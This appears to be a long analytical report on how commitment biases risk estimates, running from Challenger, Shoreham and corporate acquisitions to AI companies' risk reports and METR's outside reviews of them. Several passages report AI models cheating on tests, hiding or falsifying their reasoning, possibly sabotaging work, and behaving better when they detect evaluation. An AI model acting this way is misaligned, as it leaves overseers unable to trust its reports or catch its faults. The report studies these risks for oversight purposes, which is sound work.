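Programmers' progress estimates are closer to direct evidence of what people believe. Keil and colleagues describe a "90% complete" syndrome, in which estimates rise steadily to 90 percent and then barely move. Some projects have reportedly stayed at an estimated 90 percent for half their duration. These estimates make continuing look sensible, but programmers could make this mistake without any wish to protect a project. The last problems in software are often the hardest to foresee.

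### Acquisitions that cost more than planned

People who pay a lot for something usually expected a lot from it, so their reluctance to give it up may have nothing to do with the price. *In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) avoids this problem by studying acquisitions whose cost rose or fell after the buyer had signed the contract.

When a company buys another with its own shares, the contract often fixes the number of shares, so the dollar price depends on what the shares are worth when the deal closes. Suppose a buyer agrees to pay one million shares worth $100 each. If the stock market rises 8.5 percent before the deal closes and the buyer's shares rise by the same percentage, the acquisition costs $108.5 million instead of $100 million, though the buyer's managers made the same decision.

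Guenzel matched 279 acquisitions that American companies had later sold or otherwise disposed of completely with similar ones that companies had kept. An increase in market returns between signing and closing from the 25th to the 75th percentile, a difference of 8.5 percentage points, raised the cost of the acquisition and reduced the rate of later sales by 8 to 9 percent.

A rising market might affect later sales for other reasons, so Guenzel also tested market movements after deals had closed and market movements for deals whose contracts fixed the price in dollars. Neither predicted sales, which suggests that the extra cost was responsible.

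The effect was 30 to 50 percent smaller after the chief executive who had led the acquisition left. Personal responsibility therefore seems to matter in real companies, as it did in Staw's original experiment. But at least half of the effect remained under successors, perhaps because board members and other executives shared the commitment. If so, replacing an AI company's founder would remove only part of a similar effect.

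Guenzel's model explains the result without any error in belief. In slightly simplified form, managers sell an acquisition if

X < −κ × C

Here X is what the company gains by keeping the business instead of selling it, so a negative X is a loss. C is what the company paid for the business, and κ (kappa) is how strongly past costs make managers reluctant to sell. If κ is 0.02 and the company paid $100 million, managers keep the business until the loss exceeds $2 million. If the company paid $108.5 million, they keep it until the loss exceeds $2.17 million. They know the size of the loss in both cases but find it more painful to give up something that cost more.

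The same pattern of sales would appear if the higher cost led managers to underestimate their losses. The study is good evidence that past costs affect what companies do, but it cannot show whether they affect what executives believe. In the 2020 version, Guenzel estimated that companies' shares did 3.8 percent worse than expected during the delay before a sale. According to the later manuscript, the cost of delay is hard to measure because detailed data on sale prices and the acquired businesses' cash flows are lacking.

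### What people at NASA thought the Shuttle's risk was

On January 28, 1986, the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, describes estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew that ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the very low ones. If the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

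Feynman also collected estimates of the risk from the main engines alone.

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The independent engineer gave the highest estimate of the risk, as one would expect if commitment lowers risk estimates. But Marshall's engineers had also committed years of work to the Shuttle, and their estimate was more than 300 times the managers'. Commitment to the programme cannot explain that gap unless the managers were much more committed than the engineers. The engineers' estimate may have been higher because they knew more about the hardware.

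The managers' figure may not have been a sincere estimate. In one document, NASA argued that because the Shuttle carried people, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be. He concluded that management exaggerated the Shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy", but did not say whether the exaggeration was for internal use or for outsiders.

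Challenger was lost on the Shuttle programme's 25th flight. The 24 successful flights before it were hardly any evidence for the managers' risk estimate of 1 in 100,000 per flight over the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100. The chance of 24 successes in a row is almost 100 percent at the managers' estimate and 79 percent at the engineers', so the successes were only about 1.3 times as likely if the managers were right. The loss of Challenger was 1,000 times as likely if the engineers were right.

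NASA lost a second Shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. By July 2005 it had lost two Shuttles in 113 flights, or 1 in 57, according to The New York Times (2005). The chance of at least two losses in that many flights would have been less than one in a million if the managers' figure had been right, and about 31 percent if the engineers' figure had been right.

The engineers were probably too optimistic as well. NASA later recalculated the risk of the early flights in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, using what it had learned in 30 years of operations. Westgard (2011), in *Re-assessing Risk Assessment*, quotes a newspaper report that put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine missions. That is 11 times the engineers' figure and about 11,000 times the managers'. The chance of nine such flights without a disaster is (8/9)⁹, or 35 percent, so luck played a large part in the early successes.

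Both groups therefore erred in the same direction. Commitment could have lowered everyone's estimate, but so could not knowing how a new vehicle might fail. John Shannon, who managed the Shuttle programme at the time of the recalculation, gave the second explanation, and collectSPACE quotes him as saying "there was no way to know at the time".

Nobody could have known the Shuttle's exact risk, but NASA had a useful warning from earlier rockets. Its range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, roughly 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. The Shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters, so these risks have to be doubled. Starting from 1 in 50 gives a risk of about 1 in 25 from the boosters alone, which is closer to the recalculated risk than either the engineers' or the managers'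 estimates. NASA officials dismissed the comparison because the earlier rockets had carried no crew.

### How damage became acceptable

The O-ring that failed on Challenger was a rubber seal that kept hot gas from escaping between sections of a booster. The designers had not expected gas to erode the seals, but it did on several flights, once through a third of a seal's radius. Tests had shown that a seal would fail if cut one radius deep, so officials said they had "a safety factor of three".

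Feynman objected that a safety factor is the extra strength engineers give a bridge so that it can carry its expected load without damage. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under that load, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing. NASA also didn't know why some flights eroded the seals more than others, so it had no basis for assuming that the next flight wouldn't erode them three times as much.

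He found similar reasoning about the engines. The original rule required two sample engines to each run without failure for twice as long as NASA planned to use the engine. NASA later applied the rule to separate parts and eventually let some turbine blades run for up to 1,375 seconds (adjusted for power level), the running time at which inspectors had found the earliest cracks.

Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that the sociologist Diane Vaughan found from National Archives records that NASA had consistently followed a clear decision-making procedure. She had set out to study the disaster as a case of misconduct, and the commission's report had led her to expect "amoral, calculating managers". According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she also found that NASA's formal "waivers", which commission members had treated as reckless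 decisions to ignore requirements, were part of the rules.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan describes a process she calls the normalisation of deviance. Engineers noticed damage, formally acknowledged that it might be dangerous, analysed it and accepted the risk. After the Shuttle flew and returned, they compared any new damage with what they had accepted at the previous review.

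Small steps of this kind can add up. Suppose reviewers accept damage up to 20 percent deeper than the worst that has already flown safely. After eight such steps, they accept damage 4.3 times as deep as at the start, without having approved a large increase at any one step. An AI company could drift in the same way if it judged each model's failures in safety tests against those of the last model it released without an accident.

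Feynman compared relying on past flights to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette. Vaughan wrote that "no one was playing 'Russian roulette'", because analysis of the damage and the success of later missions had convinced people it was safe to fly. Feynman also thought officials had fooled themselves, so the two accounts disagree less than these remarks suggest. But he blamed management for much of the exaggeration, while Vaughan, in a passage quoted in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, wrote that "engineers and managers together" had come to see the situation as normal.

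Normalisation differs from motivated reasoning in that it can also mislead people with no stake in the launch. If motivated reasoning were the cause, a reviewer with no stake would see more danger in the same file. In Vaughan's account, such a reviewer who followed NASA's procedures would compare the damage with that on earlier flights and reach the same reassuring answer. New managers might correct motivated reasoning, but normalisation would continue until somebody compared the damage with the original design.

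The loss of Columbia supports Vaughan's explanation. A piece of insulating foam broke off during launch and damaged the left wing. Foam had struck Shuttles before, and NASA had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem, much as it had accepted eroded seals. Columbia was lost seventeen years after Challenger, so the wishes of a few managers can't easily explain both accidents.

Vaughan's account fits the years before Challenger better than the final hours. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F. Under pressure from NASA, their managers overruled them, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F. The engineers did not regard this launch as normal, although they lacked enough data to persuade NASA. Motivated reasoning could explain the managers' decision, but so could a willingness to take a risk they recognised.

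### Shoreham and Ravenswood

In 1966 the Long Island Lighting Company announced that it would build a nuclear power plant at Shoreham, New York, for an estimated $75 million. Ross and Staw (1993) describe in *Organizational Escalation and Exit* how the cost rose to more than $5 billion over the next 23 years. Consumer prices roughly quadrupled in that time, so the cost after inflation was still about 17 times the original estimate. The company abandoned the plant under an agreement with New York State, without having put it into operation.

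Staw and Ross had argued in 1987 that the reasons for persisting change as a project ages. A company first invests because it expects a good return. When results disappoint, the people who chose the project want to justify their decision to themselves and others. Later, jobs, budgets and political alliances come to depend on the project, so it can survive after its economic case has collapsed and its first supporters have left. Staw and Ross later concluded that the Shoreham case supported a model in which escalation develops over time.

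If this is right, self-justification matters most in the middle of a project. By the end, the company's leaders could see the project accurately and still find it hard to stop. An AI company with thousands of employees and large contracts for computing power might keep building for the same reason, whatever its leaders thought of the risk.

Shoreham's record contains estimates of cost, not of the chance of an accident, and the low 1966 estimate does not prove bias. The company could not have foreseen the oil crises of the 1970s or the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which greatly increased Shoreham's costs.

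A company can also spend far more on a project than it is worth through decisions that each look reasonable. If it believes that another $1 billion will complete a plant worth $1.5 billion, it should continue. If it is wrong about this five times, it will have spent $5 billion. But after two or three overruns it should expect another, and if it keeps underestimating the cost, its estimates are biased, whatever the reason.

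A few years before Shoreham, Consolidated Edison, New York City's electricity company, applied to build a reactor at Ravenswood in Queens. Opponents formed a committee, and people arriving at public meetings received leaflets headed "No Hiroshima in New York". According to the American Nuclear Society's *Showdown at Shoreham*, the company withdrew its application early in the licensing process and never ordered the plant.

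Consolidated Edison withdrew when doing so would cost it little. It had less to justify than the Long Island company did later, which fits the theory that commitment makes it harder to turn back. But its executives did not necessarily estimate the risk better, since they may have thought the reactor was safe and given up because of the opposition. Nobody knows whether the plant would have been a failure, either.

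### Cases chosen after they fail

Researchers seldom write about projects like Ravenswood. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Cutting Your Losses* draws on more than 40 escalated technology projects, but reports only about a dozen published studies of how organisations stop, few of them based on real projects. Successful projects that struggled for a time get even less attention.

Suppose 100 projects receive a serious warning. Forty stop and sixty continue. Of the sixty, 54 succeed (90 percent) and six end in disaster. Someone who studies only the disasters will miss the 54 successes. They will find that all six projects continued despite a warning, and may conclude that persistence leads to disaster. Whether the sixty were right to continue depends on what was at stake, because a 10 percent chance of failure might be acceptable for a payroll system but not for a crewed spacecraft.

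The same problem affects conclusions about managers' beliefs. If the managers of all 60 projects had put the chance of disaster at 1 percent, the six failures would show that they were too optimistic as a group, since they should have expected fewer than one. If only the six disasters left a record, nobody could tell whether their managers were biased or had made fair estimates and been unlucky. Researchers would need to collect estimates from every project before learning how it ended.

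Keil and colleagues ran their survey partly to deal with this problem. They begin with California's computer system for child-support payments, which the state cancelled in 1997 after spending $100 million on it directly. Some practitioners had argued that such disasters are rare but visible, while many successes go unnoticed. Others thought that companies hide most of their failures. The survey asked auditors about their last five projects, so that they could not pick only the memorable ones, and this gave a rough answer to how common such failures are.

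Companies also reverse their decisions more often than famous failures suggest. *Why Mergers Fail and How to Spot Trouble Early*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that large American companies in the S&P 500 eventually undid 46 percent of their acquisitions over a quarter of a century. They took ten years on average, which suggests that companies can turn back but are slow to do so. However, a company may sell a business for reasons other than failure.

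Investigators who know the outcome may also pick out the warnings that mattered and overlook many others that came to nothing. Feynman partly guarded against this by examining parts of the Shuttle that had not failed. Challenger's main engines worked perfectly on its last flight, yet NASA had relaxed its standards for them much as it had for the boosters. Feynman found no gradual weakening of standards among the people who checked the flight software, and he praised their work, although they belonged to the same programme and faced the same launch schedule.

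## What people inside and outside AI companies say about the risk

Feynman could see how much the Shuttle's engineers and managers disagreed because both groups gave figures for the same danger. The equivalent comparison for AI is between people who work at the companies building it and equally knowledgeable people who work elsewhere. Several surveys cover AI researchers' views on risk, but none of those described here makes that comparison well.

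### Surveys of AI researchers

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is a survey that recorded participants' roles. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about a tenth) took part. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the table shows the average ratings for six of them. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

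| Statement | Industry | Academics | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.57 | 3.27 | 1.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 3.50 | 3.09 | 2.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.71 | 3.95 | 4.71 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.71 | 2.93 | 1.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 2.93 | 3.18 | 1.86 |
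| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 1.86 | 2.29 | 2.14 |

People in industry were less worried than academics on the first three statements and more worried on the last three. The gap of 0.30 on whether the risks are overstated fits the claim, but the percentages Field reports for each role imply that only 14 people in industry and 57 academics answered. With groups that small, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 1.0, so there may be no gap. "Industry" also includes engineers at companies that only use machine learning and have made no commitment to building advanced AI.

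The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is too large to be due to chance. But most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme, and people who fear AI are more likely to go into safety work. The safety researchers have also built their careers on a particular view of the danger.

Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the arguments. Most participants knew little or nothing about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as self-preservation. Those who knew more about it were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Field also randomly assigned participants to read one of four short texts, three of which warned about advanced technology. Their views barely changed, whichever text they read. This counts slightly against his explanation, though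 a few minutes of reading is a weak test of it.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) also found a difference between sectors, in a much larger survey of 4,260 researchers who had published AI papers. In answers given in the summer of 2024, those who worked in firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. This fits the claim of bias, but it is an opinion about the public and doesn't show how large respondents think the risk is. Someone who put the chance of disaster at 20 percent could agree if they thought the public put it at 60 percent.

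When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3 percent named existential risk. The other 97 percent did not necessarily think the risk was negligible, because a researcher who gives extinction a 5 percent chance may still worry more about misinformation, which is already a problem.

O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a finding that runs against the claim. Sociologists of technology have found that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step removed. This was also true at NASA, where the engineers who worked on the hardware were less confident than the managers. If AI companies are similar, the widest gap may be between executives and their own engineers, and a survey that groups everyone in a firm together would not show it.

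The usual source for probability estimates is a series of surveys by the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 participants. One question asked how likely it was that advances in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Those figures combine answers from company and university researchers.

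The same paper reports a mean answer of 50.5 percent to nearly the same question from the audience of a public event on the subject at Harvard, asked before the event. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most. The surveys of Field and O'Donovan could have a similar problem, because at most one in ten of the people they contacted took part, and those people may have been unusually worried or unusually annoyed by other people's worry.

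Two newer surveys don't provide a comparison by employer either. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, a policy preference rather than a risk estimate. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts from universities, industry, government and civil society estimated how severe various harms would be over five years. A breakdown of those estimates by employer would be more useful than an agreement scale, but "industry" would again have to be narrowed to the companies building advanced AI.

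A survey designed for the purpose would ask staff at those companies, and outsiders matched to them by field and seniority, to estimate the probability of a defined harm by a fixed date. It would need about 250 people in each group to detect a gap as small as the one in Field's data, which was a quarter of a standard deviation. It would have to be anonymous and record each person's job, shares and starting date.

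To tell whether commitment changes people's risk estimates or AI companies attract people who already hold those estimates, researchers should survey people when they apply for jobs, then follow those who turn down an offer and those who join, including any who later leave.

### Founders before and after

Founders have commented publicly on AI risk for years, so in principle anyone can compare what they said before and after starting a company. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects some of the best-known remarks.

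Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In May 2023, as OpenAI's chief executive, he signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which put the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Neither statement gives a probability. AI could be the greatest threat to humanity at 3 percent or at 50 percent, so Altman's estimate could have halved between 2015 and 2023 and he could still have made both statements.

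Elon Musk called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization" in 2017, six years before he founded xAI. More recently, he has given risk estimates in the same range as those of other chief executives. It is hard to say which of his statements came before he committed to building advanced AI, because he had already helped found OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018.

In 2023, Dario Amodei put the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent. He had co-founded Anthropic two years earlier, after several years at OpenAI. An earlier estimate would help show whether building advanced AI had biased his view only if it dated from before he joined OpenAI.

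Risk estimates can be compared only if they measure the same thing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates by well-known people, including 46 percent from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and warns that many of these people give no time frame and mean different things by "doom". Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". This sounds more alarmed than his earlier estimate, but it could mean a higher probability, an earlier date or both.

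Founders also have reasons to talk about danger whatever they believe. A company that warns its product could end civilisation is also telling investors that the product will be extremely powerful. Warnings can attract researchers who care about safety and build support for regulations that a large company can afford more easily than a small one. But alarming statements may also frighten customers and invite lawsuits. A founder's stated estimate could therefore be higher or lower than the private one.

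Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI, thinks the risk that AI developers state in public is usually lower than the risk they describe in private. In posts quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt and wrote that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language in the press to sound sensible. Coxon had heard these people speak privately, but he was also explaining why he had quit. If he is right, some public estimates are low because people want to sound sensible, not because their beliefs have changed.

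### Alarm inside the companies

Many people who still work at AI companies say the danger is serious. In July 2026, 1,171 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that AI capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind as putting the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 percent or more, which he called "ridiculously high".

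The employees who spoke to Mills disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problem of controlling the strongest models could be solved, while others wanted their companies to stop training new ones. Another proposal was to keep future models for internal use. The employees were concerned because training by trial and error rewards models for passing tests, and more capable models get better at passing them by cheating. Researchers used to catch this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but the employees said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it.

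OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. In these replies, neither company said how large it thinks the danger is.

These employees see danger despite their commitment to building advanced AI. In Kunda's account of motivated reasoning, people accept an unwelcome conclusion when they can no longer build a plausible case against it, and a model that misleads its own testers is hard to explain away. But the employees' estimates could still be lower than if they had seen the same evidence from outside the companies. Nanda's 10 percent is high for someone describing his own industry's product, but Geoffrey Irving, who worked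 on safety at OpenAI and DeepMind before moving to the British government's AI Security Institute, gives about a 50 percent chance that everyone dies in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). Irving's estimate might be higher because he is free of a company's influence, or he might have been more worried than Nanda all along.

It is also unclear how typical the alarmed employees are. Two dozen sources are a tiny fraction of the two companies' staff, and employees who aren't worried have little reason to contact a reporter. Many more people signed the statement, but signing required less sacrifice than resigning would have. The signers asked the American government to support developing tools for slowing AI, and they did not ask any company to slow down alone.

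### What can be scored

Nobody can check the estimates of catastrophe yet, but the dates for many forecasts about AI's abilities have passed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of these forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public far underestimated progress, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever company leaders said would happen in six months took six to eighteen.

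Some outsiders greatly underestimated how fast AI would progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. The proof was found with an unreleased version of the company's model Claude. Todd had forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 94 percent by September.

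*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the website AI Forecast Ledger, is much less favorable to the leaders. It marks individual predictions by Amodei, Altman and Musk as missed, including Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The two assessments are partly compatible, because a prediction that comes true ten months late is a miss on the website but a small error by Todd's measure. The website also collects the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be the boldest.

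Todd also rates *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress by independent forecasters, as one of the most accurate forecasts, which makes it harder to attribute the company leaders' good results to their position. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and later raised this estimate to about 75 percent. Like the company leaders, they had predicted faster progress than occurred, though they had no AI company to promote and feared the outcome.

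The wording of a question matters here too. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reported that LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts, expected less progress than company leaders did, and that the average expert saw only a 23 percent chance of rapid progress by 2030. But as a correction discussed under *Introducing LEAP* explains, the average expert was predicting that 23 percent of the panel would say in 2030 that events most resembled the rapid scenario. That is different from the chance of rapid progress, because someone could be 90 percent sure of slow progress and still expect a quarter of the panel to disagree.

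Someone who has predicted AI capabilities well may still misjudge the danger, because the danger also depends on what happens once those capabilities exist. Suppose a company leader sees a 90 percent chance that AI will outperform people at nearly all work by 2035, and a 5 percent chance of catastrophe if it does. The leader's overall risk estimate is 0.90 × 0.05, or 4.5 percent. An outsider sees only a 20 percent chance that AI will reach that level by 2035, but a 50 percent chance of catastrophe if it does. The outsider's overall estimate is 10 percent.

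If such AI arrives in 2030, the leader will have made the better forecast of capability, but it will still be unclear whether 5 or 50 percent was the better estimate of the risk once the AI exists. If the outsider accepts that the AI exists and changes nothing else, their risk estimate rises from 10 to 50 percent. So if the leader is right about the pace of progress, there could be more reason to worry about the leader's low estimate of the danger.

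Company leaders also have advantages in predicting what AI will be able to do that help less in predicting how dangerous it will be. They see unreleased models, decide how much to spend on the next one, and get results from new tests every few weeks, but they have had no comparable feedback about catastrophes.

### Responsible employees, irresponsible company

A company might act on a lower risk estimate than most of its employees hold, even if no employee's judgment is biased, because it can lose no more than everything it has. Suppose it must choose between a plan with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone and a slower one with a 2 percent chance of bankruptcy. If it counts only its owners' money, the two disasters are equally bad, since either leaves the company worth nothing. The first plan then looks better because its disaster is less likely, although every employee would rather risk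 bankruptcy.

Employees could stop a dangerous plan if they acted together, but several ordinary practices make that unlikely, even if no one intends it. Recruiters may prefer applicants who are enthusiastic about the product. Worried employees may feel sidelined and leave, and one person who refuses to do a task can be replaced. A company may also restrict sensitive test results to a few teams for security reasons, so most staff never see them.

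Risk estimates can also shrink as managers pass them up to the board. If a safety team puts a risk at 20 percent and three managers in turn each cut the figure by a quarter, the board hears 8.4 percent. Each manager may think the cut reasonably corrects for the safety team's pessimism. This resembles the "mum effect" that Keil and colleagues describe in software projects, except that here nobody hides anything.

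One objection is that employees may accept the risk knowingly. Many think a less careful rival would take their company's place if it failed, so they would choose the dangerous plan themselves. In that case, the company and its staff share the same estimate of the risk and have weighed it against the danger from such a rival. This reasoning may be sound for one company, but staff at competing companies cannot all be right that theirs is the most careful.

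Another objection is that executives may estimate the risk as higher than their employees do. Many employees of a fast-growing company regard their work as a job and have no firm view about human extinction, while their chief executives publicly give figures of 10 percent or more. At least one company has also not thoroughly filtered out dissent, since its chief scientist signs public warnings. The comments of employees who told Mills that executives were out of touch suggest that employees see more risk than executives do, but they did not give figures for either group.

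The argument is also hard to refute, because even if a company has no rule against dissent, a proponent can always suggest a subtler influence, such as hiring for "cultural fit". But a company could test the argument's predictions for a particular model by comparing the risk estimates staff give anonymously, the estimate its board receives, and the estimates of people who leave over the following year. If the argument is right, those who leave would give the highest estimates and the board would receive the lowest.

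## AI companies' risk reports checked by outside reviewers

When an AI company publishes its reasons for judging a risk to be low, outsiders can look for mistakes and see whether those mistakes tend to make the risk look smaller. Anthropic has published such arguments since 2025, and METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several of them. METR mostly agreed with Anthropic about the size of the risk, but it found faults in the evidence, and most of these faults made the models look safer.

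### What a risk report argues

A risk report is a developer's written argument about how much risk its models pose. Anthropic's own staff write its reports. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's safety framework calls for a report every three to six months, covering how harm could occur, the evidence, the safeguards and past decisions. In the framework, Anthropic says only that it will "work towards a practice of" seeking outside review.

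The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rests on eight claims. Misalignment here means that an AI pursues aims its developers did not intend. One of the claims is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed. Four narrower claims support it, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way Anthropic trained the new models, and the results of its alignment tests. Some of these claims support only the conclusion that hidden misalignment is "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them.

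A reviewer has to check how a report's claims depend on each other as well as whether each one is sound. Suppose a reader starts with odds of 1 to 4 that a model is misaligned, and each of three lines of evidence would by itself cut the odds to a third of what they were. If the three lines are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 108, a probability of about 0.9 percent. If all three rely on the same tests, they amount to one line of evidence, and the odds fall only to 1 to 12, a probability of about 7.7 percent.

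Anthropic also has internal reviewers. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company shared a draft review by its own stress-testing team, which looks for weaknesses in its safety arguments. METR received internal reviews of later reports too, and the August 2026 report includes an assessment by Claude, the company's AI model. Internal reviewers know more than outsiders, but they have made the same commitment as the people whose work they check. Researchers could test whether that commitment affects their reviews by giving both kinds of reviewer the same report and evidence. If the internal reviewers missed faults that equally expert outsiders caught, and most of those faults made the risk look smaller, commitment would be a likely cause.

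### Sabotage reports in 2025 and early 2026

In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible". It defined sabotage as actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR agreed in October 2025 that the risk was low, and found the evidence clearly presented and reasonably complete.

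METR's main disagreement was about a kind of misaligned reasoning it called "instinctual". METR thought Opus 4 could in theory do a lot of this reasoning without it being obvious in Anthropic's evaluations, which slightly reduced METR's confidence in the overall conclusion. But METR considered such reasoning unlikely, given its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities, and did not think the reasoning would create a significant risk of sabotage.

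METR found the report's reasoning mostly clear, with a few problems. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks, but had not defined those tasks precisely enough. METR also doubted that the claim held for simple reasoning. Anthropic had relied on this claim to judge how likely the model was to misbehave and how reliably monitoring would work, so both judgments might be overconfident.

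In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR, Anthropic examined eight ways the model could do harm, from planting flaws in software to distorting government decisions, and estimated how much safeguards would reduce each risk. METR agreed that the risk was again very low but not negligible.

METR's main doubt this time was whether Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough. A model that can detect a test may behave better than usual during it, which makes a good result less informative. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there might be more. It considered several of the supporting claims weak without further analysis and experiments. It was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

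Weeks of safe use are good evidence that the model has no common faults, because many people would have run into them. Safe use is much weaker evidence against rare faults, just as the Shuttle's first 24 flights were weak evidence against rare failures. Anthropic also could not have had this evidence when it decided to release the model.

### The survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report covered a different danger, that AI could automate research and development. If AI could do the work of AI researchers, for instance, its abilities might advance faster than people could make it safe. Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. Most of the company's tests of the model's ability to work alone had become too easy for it, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its employees.

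METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, describes the survey in detail. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Five of the 16 respondents did not choose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

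Anthropic followed up with those five participants and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. It then wrote, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50 percent after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer.

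Even with an accurate count, the survey couldn't establish that the risk was very low, because all 16 respondents would have given the same answer whether they put the chance at 1 percent or 45 percent. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting respondents write in any percentage.

METR also worried that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It saw no sign of strong pressure in this case, though it had only summaries of the conversations. But following up only on alarming answers can distort a result even without pressure. Suppose 16 people are evenly split on whether a model could replace a researcher, and two on each side misread the question and give the opposite answer. The count is still eight to eight. If the company questions only those who gave the alarming answer, it corrects the two who did so by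 mistake but misses the two who gave the reassuring answer by mistake. The count becomes six alarming answers to ten reassuring ones.

METR thought the wording might also have led staff to understate what the model could do. According to a label above the key question, Anthropic wanted to understand capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Based on its own experiments with programmers, METR also doubted that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their work, although such errors could push the answers either way.

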